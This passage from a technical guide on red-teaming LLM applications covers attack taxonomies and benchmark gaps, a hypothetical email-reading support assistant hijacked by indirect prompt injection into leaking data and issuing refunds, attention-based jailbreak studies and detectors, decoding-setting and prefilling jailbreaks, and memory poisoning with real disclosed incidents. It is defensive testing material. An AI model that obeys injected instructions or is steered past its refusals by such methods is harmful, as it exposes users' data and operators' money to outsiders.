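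Two experts independently classified 115 of the attacks. They chose the same cell for 86.1% and the same type for 70.4%. One accepted 92% of Gemini's choices and the other only 72%, largely because the second often wanted a more specific type. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reclassified the 200 attacks and agreed with Gemini on the goal for 94.5%, the cell for 80.5% and the type for 63.0%.

The goal labels are therefore more reliable than the labels for failed defences. In 28 of the 39 cases where the two models chose different cells, only the defence differed. The most common confusion was between persuasion and obfuscation. A red team will probably have the same trouble, since it is usually easier to see what an attack achieved than why it worked.

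These figures are about how attacks were sorted. The researchers placed the benchmarks by hand, so errors by Gemini would not change the count of six cells.

### Is coverage 25% or 80%?

The cells differ greatly in size. The six that the benchmarks test contain 409 of the 507 types, so coverage is about 80% if every type counts equally, compared with 25% if every cell does. By that measure, the benchmarks concentrate on the cells that contain most known attacks, which seems sensible.

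Iyer and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that the number of types in a cell measures how much researchers have studied it, not how dangerous it is. Service disruption has only 27 types because few people have worked on it. If somebody is running up the bill for a company's assistant, benchmarks that look for harmful text don't help the company, however many kinds they include. The researchers add that the service disruption row would stay empty however one divided the columns.

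Iyer and colleagues are right about the empty row, but their figure of 25% depends on how they drew the matrix. The benchmarks would cover three of the four goals if the columns were merged, and five of the six defences if the rows were merged. A finer division could also raise the percentage, although Iyer and colleagues claim it could only lower it. If they split indirect injection into documents and tool results, and the agent benchmarks tested both, coverage would rise to 8 of 28 cells, or 29%.

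More seriously, the 80% figure counts every type in a cell as covered even if a benchmark tests only some of them. HarmBench has 18 methods, but its four cells contain 364 types. A team planning its own tests will learn more from the list of empty cells than from either percentage, and can then decide which of those cells matter for its application.

To study the wording of prompt injections, Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks using their six categories. InjecAgent used two of the categories and AgentDojo four, so even a cell that a benchmark covers may contain little variety.

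They compared these templates with 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked an email assistant and could adapt to its defences. The competitors disguised their text in 69% of templates, compared with 5% in the benchmarks, and imitated a trusted source in 76%, compared with 35%. Part of the difference may come from the competition's use of a single kind of application, but its templates are the more relevant sample for a team testing an email assistant. A team that used public frameworks as checklists could miss the imitation of trusted sources. ATLAS has a category for it, but according to Damianakis and Psounis, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's entry on prompt injection do not.

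### Where attention, decoding and context belong

Iyer and colleagues' list has a category for decoding, but it contains only 6 of the 507 types. Only two of the six, controllable and enforced decoding, are clearly about how tokens are chosen. The others change the model's internal values or redirect a request to a different model or part of a model, and several need white-box access. Verma and colleagues put attacks that exploit decoding settings under direct attacks, but list attacks on the decoding process under inference-time attacks. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) groups output probabilities with gradients and activations in a category for attacks that use exposed signals.

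Decoding can still be vulnerable despite the small number of types. Iyer and colleagues cite results in which an attack that suppressed the scores of refusal words succeeded on 96% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 69% for GCG.

Attention has no row or column in the matrix, and Natanzi and Tang do not make it a stage either. Iyer and colleagues mention it only when suggesting how to subdivide GCG, whose "attention-aware" variants could become a separate type. They classify GCG by the string it produces, so these variants would still count as obfuscation. The omission is understandable, because attention is neither a way into the system nor an attacker's goal. Attackers change the text, which changes the attention weights. Measuring those weights may help explain a failure, but testers still have to check the model's answer or action to know that it failed.

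Attacks through the context are spread over most of the matrix. A user's message can use instructions, persuasion or disguise, an image can contain text, and a document can carry an indirect injection. The underlying list has 47 types of prompt injection but puts many attacks on memory and the context window under jailbreaking. In Natanzi and Tang's scheme, the context includes material from retrieval, prompting and tools.

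A test plan with one entry for each published attack type would therefore consist mostly of context attacks, with a few decoding attacks and probably no attention attacks. A team can avoid this imbalance by first listing the stages of its own application's pipeline, then asking what could go wrong at each, and only then adding the attack categories.

### A support assistant that reads documents and email

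Suppose the museum gives its support staff an assistant. It reads incoming email and a folder of policy documents, looks up bookings, drafts and sends replies, and can issue refunds. Somebody sends a complaint with hidden instructions in it, and the assistant replies with another customer's booking details.

The instructions entered at the retrieval and memory stage, and the harm happened at the tool and agent execution stage. Verma and colleagues would call this an infusion attack. In Iyer and colleagues' matrix, the goal is information exfiltration and the failed defence is the one against indirect injection. Under OWASP's list, the incident counts as prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, and also as excessive agency if the assistant had no need to send email without approval.

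The table below applies the same approach to the whole assistant. The category column gives the goal and the failed defence from the matrix where they fit, and otherwise explains why they don't.

| Stage | Possible failure | Category | Access needed | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging and supply chain | An altered software component runs with the assistant's permissions | Outside the matrix; supply chain risk in OWASP's list | Files and list of components | Check of origins and known flaws |
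| Retrieving documents | The search component fetches a staff file for somebody who may not read it | Information exfiltration; ordinary access control fails | Test accounts with different permissions | Comparison of what each account can retrieve |
| Reading email | The assistant follows a sender's instructions | Hijacking; indirect injection | A test mailbox and the tool logs | End-to-end attack with invented data |
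| Memory | An instruction from one email affects later conversations | Hijacking; indirect injection | Several sessions and the stored memory | Test across sessions |
| User's message | A customer talks the assistant into an abusive reply | Safety bypass; persuasion | Black-box | Conversations with human or automated attackers |
| Attention | No failure by itself; the model may give untrusted text a large weight | No row or column | White-box | Diagnosis of a failure already found |
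| Decoding | A reply that is usually safe breaks a rule on some runs | Safety bypass; defence depends on the cause | Black-box for repeated runs; settings or probabilities for more detail | Repeated runs under recorded settings |
| Output filter | Private data passes the filter in a disguised form | Information exfiltration; obfuscation | Text before and after the filter | Comparison with and without the filter |
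| Tool call | The assistant issues a refund that nobody approved | Hijacking; defence depends on the route | Dummy payment service and its logs | End-to-end test of the action |
| Deployment | One email triggers long and expensive processing | Service disruption; indirect injection | Records of tokens, time and cost | Load and cost test with a spending limit |

The museum's developers could run most of these tests, apart from those in the attention row, with test accounts, logs and a copy of the application. They would probably start with refunds and private data, where a failure would do the most harm, rather than follow the table's order.

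The tests should include ordinary requests too, since an innocent question from a staff member could bring up a file they should not see.

The rows also overlap, because an unapproved refund might begin with an email, a stored memory or a customer's message. If the end-to-end refund test fails, the logs should contain the text that reached the model and the request the model sent to the payment service. The team can then test the earlier stage and the payment service separately.

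## Testing attention: what it explains and what it cannot show

Suppose the refund test on the museum's support assistant fails. The logs show that the model received an email with hidden instructions and then requested a refund, but not why it followed the email instead of its operator. A tester might look for the reason in the attention weights, which determine how strongly each position draws on earlier ones, but these weights are easy to misread.

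### Do jailbreaks draw attention away from the harmful request?

One hypothesis about jailbreaks is that the text around a harmful request makes the model pay less attention to the harmful words as it begins its answer, so it does not refuse.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, examined this in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families. For each of 100 harmful requests, they added up the attention that the last position of the input gave to the words of the request, just before the model produced its first token. They did this with and without the jailbreak text and divided one sum by the other:

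$$r = \frac{p_{\text{with}}}{p_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{with}}$ is the request's total attention weight when the jailbreak text surrounds it, and $p_{\text{without}}$ is its weight without that text. An attention rate $r$ of 0.3 means the request kept 30% of its original weight. The researchers calculated the rate separately for every head in every layer.

During GCG's automatic search for an attack string, the median rate on Gemma 2 fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. Any added text takes some attention from the request, because attention weights add up to one. But the string's length stayed the same throughout the search, so length cannot explain the fall.

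The other two attack families were AutoDAN, which refines the text around a request, and many-shot jailbreaking, which puts a series of example exchanges before it. Hu and colleagues replaced random parts of the finished jailbreak texts with meaningless placeholders. The more of the original text they kept, the more often the attacks succeeded and the lower the attention rate was. This is only a correlation, because the placeholders also remove any other effects of the text they replace.

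The proposed defence, Attention Sharpening, applies a temperature below one inside the attention calculation, which exaggerates the differences between the weights on the user's text. The researchers compared it with two defences that alter the user's text. They used only jailbreaks that had already worked, so the success rate without a defence is 100% by design. They also had GPT-4 compare the models' answers to 805 ordinary requests with those of an older model.

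| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary answers preferred to the older model's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% |
| Attention Sharpening | 51% | 80.7% |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% |

With sharpening, the success rate ranged from 28% on Gemma 2 to 75% on Mistral. Token Highlighter did slightly better on both averages but needs extra memory to compute gradients.

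The result doesn't settle whether lost attention causes jailbreaks. Sharpening might concentrate attention on the harmful request and so trigger a refusal. Or it might concentrate attention on the jailbreak text, leaving even less for the request, so that the model loses track of the request and gives a useless answer. Hu and colleagues suggest both explanations. The attack would fail either way, so its success rate can't show which is correct.

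### What happens when researchers change attention directly

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) provide stronger evidence for GCG in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They took 1,000 successful attacks on a small Gemma 2 model and blocked different later parts of the text from attending to the attack string. The attacks consistently failed when they blocked the last few tokens before the answer, which belong to the chat format, but only occasionally when they blocked other parts.

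They also measured how much each part of the input contributed at that point, using both the attention weights and the value vectors. GCG strings contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful request contributed very little. Suppressing this effect at least halved the success rate with little harm to ordinary performance, so attention is part of the reason this one family of attacks works.

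A model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak succeeds. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) measured how much individual heads in two Llama models contributed to an internal pattern associated with refusal. Successful jailbreaks suppressed certain heads, mostly in early layers, but others in the middle layers kept responding, some even more strongly than to the same request without the jailbreak. Directly suppressing a few of the vulnerable heads made the models comply with requests they normally refuse, which shows that this suppression is enough to cause a jailbreak, though real attacks may also work in other ways.

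*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) likewise reports that jailbreaks weaken the combined influence of the heads most important for safety in Llama 2. Inattention to the request is therefore too simple an explanation. The evidence from Yin and colleagues is also fairly narrow. Of about 10,000 attack samples, only 378 for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3 met their condition that the model refused the plain request but answered the attack.

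### Shifting attention with text is not the same as changing the model

Practitioners' guides tend to confuse entering text that affects attention with altering attention directly. A guide by the security company SentinelOne presents "attention hijacking" as an attack on the attention stage and gives GCG as its example. But someone using a GCG string only types text, and any text changes the attention weights. Blocking a route or suppressing a head requires changing numbers inside the running model, which visitors to the museum's website cannot do.

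Testers can use ordinary inputs to check whether a text makes the model misbehave, but they need white-box access to the model's internals to test whether attention was the reason. A failure that appears only after someone alters the model's internal values matters if attackers could do the same, for example because the weights are public. It doesn't show whether people who can only enter text, such as visitors using a museum's chatbot, could cause the failure. A team that reports an "attention attack" should therefore say whether it used ordinary inputs or altered the model's internal values.

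### Detecting prompt injections

Attention can also be used to detect prompt injection. *Attention Tracker* (2024) describes a "distraction effect", in which certain heads shift their attention from the original instruction to an injected one. The detector measures how much attention the last token gives to the original instruction in those heads, and flags an injection when the score is low. According to the paper, the detector doesn't need training on existing collections of prompt injections.

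Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, retested the original method on five open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They point out that the method needs labelled examples to choose its attention heads, and that the original work used synthetic text for this. They also built an alternative, AttnDA, which uses all the heads and weights each one by how well it separates attacks from harmless inputs.

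The table below gives their results as AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. "Synthetic" detectors were trained on the synthetic text, and "matched" detectors were trained on other examples from the same test collection. Deepset contains short prompt injections, and the other three collections simulate assistants that use tools or read email.

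| Test collection | Attention Tracker, synthetic | Attention Tracker, matched | AttnDA, synthetic | AttnDA, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

On AgentDojo, where injections sit inside long tool results, Attention Tracker performed close to chance because its scores for attacks and harmless inputs largely overlapped. In the smallest model, about 42% of heads gave the user's task more weight when an injection was present, the opposite of the distraction effect. Attention Tracker ignores these heads, but AttnDA can use them.

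AttnDA's score of 0.94 on AgentDojo is based on only 51 samples, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.00. When it was trained on one of the other three collections instead, it scored only 0.62 to 0.65. A team would therefore need labelled attacks from its own application to train the detector. Both detectors also use a lot of memory, raising peak use from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens.

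Detecting an injection also differs from detecting that it worked. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested five methods that read a model's internal values, using two newer models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless inputs and scored successful and failed attacks separately. Attention Tracker scored much higher on successful attacks (0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma) than on failed ones (0.691 and 0.636). PIShield, a classifier trained to tell injected from clean prompts, scored higher on failed attacks (0.898 and 0.980) than on successful ones (0.637 and 0.821).

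Gupta and Tembey suggest that attention reflects how far the injected text is shaping the answer, while PIShield reacts to obvious injections, which are also easier for the model to reject. But successful attacks may have had different wording or length. On Gemma, 234 of the 569 successes were attacks the researchers had strengthened with added text. On Qwen, only 53 of the 800 were, and the gap was just as large, so the added text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Attention alone would be a poor choice for a team that wants to count attempted injections, including failed ones.

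### Tracing an answer to its source

Other methods start from a known bad answer and look for the passage that caused it. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) cuts the context into passages, typically of 100 words, and runs it through a model together with the answer. Simply averaging the attention from the answer to all the tokens in each passage would have two weaknesses. Attention tends to gather on a few tokens such as full stops, so most of the weights are noise. And if several passages lead to the same bad answer, they share the attention and each looks less important.

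AttnTrace averages the attention weights of only the five highest-weighted tokens in each passage. It repeats the calculation on 30 random subsets of the passages, so that competing passages appear together less often, and combines the scores.

In one test, the researchers inserted an instruction at five places in contexts averaging 11,000 words, and each method selected the five passages most likely to be malicious. Precision is the share of selected passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that the method selected.

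| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average of attention | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2.1 |
| Each passage tested alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 21.7 |

The second method checks how probable the answer is when each passage is the only context, without using attention. For this simple kind of injection, it performed nearly as well as AttnTrace in a fifth of the time. AttnTrace had a larger advantage when the malicious passages contained false information. On one collection, its precision and recall were both 0.95, compared with 0.77 for the second method.

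An answer can sometimes be traced without access to the weights of the model that wrote it. For answers from closed models, Wang and colleagues used the attention of a small open model that read the same context and answer. In a test with three injected instructions and answers from GPT-5, their method, AttnTrace, found 92% of the malicious passages. Removing the five passages it identified reduced the attack success rate from 60% to zero. They also traced a favourable review of an 18,350-word paper to an instruction hidden in the paper in 36 seconds.

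AttnTrace was less effective when instructions were split into four scattered pieces. It found 77% to 87% of the pieces when it returned five passages, and 88% to 98% when it returned ten, but more than half of those ten were harmless. It is also too slow to check every step of a live assistant, though running the selections in parallel would speed it up. The researchers tried to build attacks that kept attention on the malicious text low, but AttnTrace still found them.

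### Are attention weights an explanation?

All these methods face an objection that predates today's chatbots, which is that attention weights may not explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often disagreed with gradient-based measures of which inputs mattered. They also found very different weights that left the prediction unchanged. If two sets of weights lead to the same answer, it is hard to say that either one explains it. Serrano and Smith reached a similar conclusion in 2019 by removing words from texts, according to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022). They often had to remove many words before the model's decision changed, though words with the highest weights generally mattered more than those with the lowest.

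Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless as an explanation. They argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one means by the term, and that researchers can't judge the weights in isolation from the rest of the model. The alternative weights performed poorly in one of their diagnostic tests, which suggests that the learned weights had captured something useful. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side has definitive theoretical support.

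Much of this early work used older types of model. For today's models, the formula in the first section gives two reasons for caution when interpreting attention weights. A large weight on a small value vector may have little effect. Layers also repeatedly mix information between positions, so a full stop in a late layer may carry information from the whole sentence before it.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which match human intuition, from faithful ones, which describe what actually produces the behaviour. Only an intervention can show that an explanation is faithful. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the average attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% in four small models, expecting the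 models to use context better. Two models showed no effect, one may have become worse, and the fourth had gains and losses that cancelled out. They call average attention "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

That experiment involved no jailbreaks, and the two Llama models had only two runs each. It also slightly raised an average, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues completely cut a specific route. The two results are compatible if particular routes matter in particular attacks but averages over many heads are a poor guide to causes. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) addresses this problem by learning a weight for each head so that attention predicts the effect of removing a passage. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, this method beat the simple average on prompt injections but did worse on passages with false information, perhaps because the important heads vary with the task.

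### When a team should spend time on attention

Attention is most useful for diagnosing a known failure in a model whose weights the team holds. In the refund case, the team could use tracing to shortlist suspect passages in a long context. It should then remove them and repeat the request several times. If the refunds stop, this is causal evidence that at least one of the passages mattered, which attention weights alone could not provide. With a short context, the team can skip the tracing and remove passages directly. It should remove them in groups as well as singly, because if only one copy of an instruction is removed, a second may keep the attack working.

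If the museum rents its model, it can still trace the email with an open model and repeat the request without the email. Studying individual attention heads is mainly useful to developers who can retrain or modify the model. The museum doesn't need to know which heads were involved to require staff approval for each refund.

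## Testing decoding: sampling settings and exposed probabilities

Once the museum's developers think they have fixed the refund problem, they will send the hostile email to the support assistant again. If the assistant ignores it once, that is only weak evidence that the fix works, because the assistant draws its tokens at random. The next run could end in a refund, and a change in the decoding settings could make that more likely.

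### How temperature changes a rare answer

Suppose an answer can continue in only two ways. One starts a refusal, and the other, with a score 4 lower, starts to comply. The softmax formula from the first section then gives the second continuation a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $e$ is about 2.718. The last column of the table shows whether nucleus sampling, with its share set at 95%, would keep the second continuation.

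| Temperature | Refusal | Compliance | Compliance kept by nucleus sampling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 0.03% | No |
| 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | No |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% | Yes |

At a temperature of 1 without nucleus sampling, a tester who tries once has about a 98% chance of seeing a refusal. Nucleus sampling raises that to 100%, because the refusal alone exceeds the 95% threshold and the sampler drops the other continuation. At a temperature of 2, the refusal's probability is below 95%, so the sampler keeps both continuations. A result for one combination of settings may therefore not hold for another.

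This example is simplified, because a real refusal depends on many tokens. A model that doesn't open with its usual refusal may still refuse in other words, or start to comply and then stop, so testers have to read the whole answer to tell whether it refused.

### The 2023 and 2024 findings

In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues found that changing the generation settings, without rewording the request, was enough to make open models answer harmful requests they normally refused. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, tried this on five open models with 160 forbidden questions, generating 50 answers to each under different settings.

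| Model | Success with one ordinary answer | Success in any of 50 answers, changed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 52% | 95% |
| ChatGLM3 | 38% | 80% |
| Llama 2 | 31% | 72% |
| Llama 3 | 39% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 | 39% | 44% |

The comparison favours the attack, since 50 answers give a model more chances to fail than one does. For Llama 3.1, the extra attempts alone might explain the five-point gap. The middle column is high partly because models usually answered questions on some topics, such as political activities, without any attack.

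Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed an explanation. They argued that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product of two factors:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token, $h_1$, times the probability of the rest, $h_{>1}$, given that token. Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor. If the second factor stays close to one, a model that happens to sample $h_1$ will probably go on to finish the harmful answer.

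To test this, the researchers compared versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with and without safety training. The two versions of each model differed most in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The researchers also made the versions without safety training start their answers with the opening words of a refusal. This alone cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to as little as 2.1% for Llama 2, and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

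They then trained the safety-trained Llama 2 further, on artificial answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. The success rate of attacks that change decoding settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on one set of requests and from 84.3% to 1.0% on another. The training also helped against GCG and against prefilling, in which the user writes the first words of the model's answer. The model's ordinary answers got only slightly worse.

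More recent work has also tried to make safety training affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that, averaged over three models, suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signals of detecting harm grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. These signals are clearest when researchers insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, which suggests a way to detect a harmful answer before it is finished.

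### Do newer models refuse consistently?

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix the random draws) at each temperature. A judge model labelled each answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. Between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model, received more than one label. The average was 24.9%, but it falls to 11.4% if partial help counts as refusal. More than half of the requests with mixed labels therefore received only refusals and partial help.

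Higher temperatures made the labels less consistent. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, Llama 3.1 had mixed labels for 5.1% of requests. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the figure was 23.6%. The models' average compliance was lowest at this temperature, perhaps because some answers were too incoherent to be useful.

Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee identical answers. Qwen 2.5 gave the same text five times for only 17.6% of requests, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. The judge also added some inconsistency by sometimes giving different labels to identical answers.

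For Llama 3.1, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. Red-teamers, however, are looking for the exceptions. If a model refuses a request 19 times and complies once, the majority label is a refusal, and a single test will probably match that label and miss the compliance.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven models, including the recent Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. For each request that a model refused under greedy decoding, they sampled ten new answers at a high temperature. On average, 91.9% of these answers were still refusals. The lowest rate for any model and test set was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8, the largest of the seven, so a newer or larger model is not necessarily more consistent. For 14.5% to 38.2% of refused requests, at least one of the ten answers was coherent and not a refusal. Not all of these were safety failures,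 because the models had also refused some harmless requests.

Howard and colleagues also propose a defence in which the software first generates the beginning of the greedy answer. If this looks like a refusal, the software completes and returns it. Otherwise, the software discards it and samples an answer in the usual way. This raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3% and added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for other requests. The defence offers no protection when the greedy answer is harmful.

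*SafeChain* (2025) found that models that write out long reasoning before they answer also became less safe as temperature rose, while the settings that discard unlikely tokens made little difference. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trained such models to decide whether a request is safe before reasoning about it. Even after this training, more random decoding led to more harmful answers, and temperature again had the largest effect.

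*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found this effect in all the Llama-based models it tested but could not detect it in the Mistral-based ones, so a team has to test its own model. Comparing models is also difficult because their default settings differ. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ran each open model with its suggested settings, and the three it gives as examples had temperatures of 0.6, 0.7 and 1.1. This shows how the models behave as supplied, but it can't separate the effect of the model from that of its settings.

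### Changes that make a model faster

Operators can also change a model's answers when they try to save computing time. One technique lets the model stop at an intermediate layer, called an exit, and choose its next token from there. This changes the scores used in decoding, not the decoding itself. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (October 2026) tested whether exiting early affects jailbreaks. They added exits after layers 15, 18 and 21 to two Llama models with 32 layers. They ran GCG at each exit and on the full model, using 50 harmful requests from each of two benchmarks.

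| Model | Shallowest exit, HarmBench / AdvBench | Full model, HarmBench / AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36% / 46% | 44% / 54% |
| Llama 3 | 4% / 2% | 28% / 28% |

Attacks succeeded less often at the shallowest exit, but for Llama 2 the difference was small. The shallow version of Llama 3 was also much less capable. It scored 31% on MMLU, compared with 62% for the full model, and guessing on this multiple-choice test would score about 25%. It may have resisted attacks partly because it was worse at following any instruction. But the exit after layer 21 matched the full model on MMLU, though not on other tests, and attacks on it succeeded only 12% of the time, so capability may not be the whole explanation. The study used a single attack and two older models. It also optimised each attack string for a particular exit, so it doesn't show whether a string that fails at one depth would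 work at another.

Another technique, speculative decoding, has a small model draft several tokens for a larger one to check. Howard and colleagues note that this can preserve the larger model's probabilities exactly. Some versions gain speed by accepting drafts more freely, and *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method for recovering safety in them while keeping the speed. An operator who adopts either technique should repeat the refusal tests, even though the original model's weights have not changed.

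### What a defender checks

Only a few of the catalogued attack types involve decoding, so these checks can be a small part of a test plan. The team first lists what the product lets users control or see, including sampling settings, token probabilities, required output formats and the option to write the start of an answer.

Many hosted services now allow very little control over decoding. In 2024 Qi and colleagues noted that Anthropic's interface for Claude supported prefilling. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, these models reject prefilling and requests that force a tool call. The guide also states that developers should leave out the sampling settings. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 states that any non-default sampling value returns an error. According to the documentation for Kimi, the model family of the Chinese company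 Moonshot, the temperature of one model cannot be changed.

The rules for sampling settings and token probabilities can vary between models from the same company. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings, but that GPT-5.2 does when its reasoning is turned off. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that token probabilities are not available for reasoning models. Users worked out some of these rules by sending requests and checking the responses, and a test team should do the same.

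The team then checks whether refusals hold across the permitted range. A museum visitor can't change any settings, so the museum only needs to test the ones it uses or might switch to. A company that sells access to a model has to test everything its interface accepts, including combinations. Testers should send the same requests, including legitimate ones, several times at each setting. They should score incoherent answers separately, or a model that produces nonsense could appear safe.

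Output constraints also need testing. A grammar constraint lets the model choose only tokens that keep its answer valid in a required format. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) notes that researchers have used such constraints both to enforce safety rules and to get round them. The museum should make sure its booking format gives the model a valid way to refuse.

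If a product returns probabilities, testers can look for requests that the model only narrowly refused. In one of Howard and colleagues' tests, 87 of Qwen2.5's 91 refusals of harmful requests started with the same words. A low probability for those words would be a useful warning on that model, but not a measure of harm, since the model may refuse in other words. Attackers can use the probabilities too. Najmuldeen and Mousavi point out that automatic searches for attack strings rely on gradients or output probabilities.

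Removing an option prevents users from misusing it but doesn't repair the model. The provider's own settings may still sample randomly, so a rare failure can still happen. Attackers may also reach the same weakness through text alone, such as a GCG string that makes a compliant opening more probable. The further training by Qi and colleagues made GCG, prefilling and changed settings less successful, which suggests that all three partly exploit the same weakness. After removing an option, a team should therefore rerun the failed requests with the remaining settings and test related text-only attacks. It should also check every service that offers the model, since each may have its own rules. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, for instance, lists the few sampling values that Amazon's cloud service accepts for that model.

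A publisher cannot enforce such restrictions on a model with open weights. Anyone who downloads the model can choose any decoding settings, alter the token scores before sampling, write the start of the answer, or leave out a defence like the one by Howard and colleagues. The publisher should therefore test well beyond the recommended settings before release. Deeper safety training is built into the weights, but users can weaken that too. Qi and colleagues' improved model was still vulnerable to further training on harmful examples.

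The museum would be better off running an open model on its own server. Other people could do what they liked with their own copies, but the museum would still control decoding on the copy that handles its refunds.

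## Testing the context: conversations, documents, tools and memory

A museum that runs its own model controls the decoding settings but only part of the context. Visitors can type anything, and anyone can email its support assistant. In normal use, the context is the only part of the pipeline that outsiders can write to, so most tests of an application change something in the context and check what the assistant does.

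The text in the context comes from several sources, and developers make a different assumption about each:

| Source | What developers assume | How it can fail | What reveals the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's turns | Each request can be judged as it arrives | Harmless-looking questions lead step by step to an answer the model would refuse if asked directly | The whole conversation, since no single message need look harmful |
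| Long inputs | More text adds information without weakening the rules | Many examples of bad behaviour outweigh safety training | Refusals become rarer as the input grows |
| Retrieved documents | A document supplies facts, not orders | The assistant obeys the document or gives a slanted answer | The answer changes when testers remove the document |
| Tool results | The result is only the tool's reply | An outsider's text inside the result sets off another action | The logs show a tool call that the user's request didn't need |
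| Stored memory | Saved notes reflect the user's wishes | An instruction saved in one session affects later ones | Odd behaviour in a new session stops when testers clear the memory |

Retrieved documents and tool results are the main routes for indirect prompt injection, and tool results are especially easy to trust too much. The museum's booking system is reliable, but a booking may include a special-requests field containing whatever the visitor typed. Testers therefore need to know who can write to each field as well as which tool returned it. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *InjecAgent* that injections worked more often in fields that accept any text, such as the body of a post, than in restricted ones, such as the name of a calendar event. They think instructions blend in better in free-text fields.

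Such attacks also affect real products. In June 2025 the security company Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract data by sending a crafted email, without the user clicking anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers.

Memory poisoning means getting an instruction into an assistant's stored notes. *Bad Memory* (2026) compares it to cross-site scripting, a web attack. In the "reflected" form, malicious code takes effect only on a particular request, while in the "stored" form the website saves the code and serves it to later visitors. Similarly, an ordinary injection affects the task in which the assistant reads it, but a poisoned memory can affect every session that loads it.

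A memory test has to continue after the first conversation ends. The tester opens a new session, makes an ordinary request and compares the response with one from a session with a clean memory. In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions in a document could manipulate the long-term memory of Google's Gemini when the user's later messages triggered them. Google rated the risk as low, partly because Gemini notifies users when it updates its memory. Testers of similar products should check that such a notice appears.

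### The instruction hierarchy

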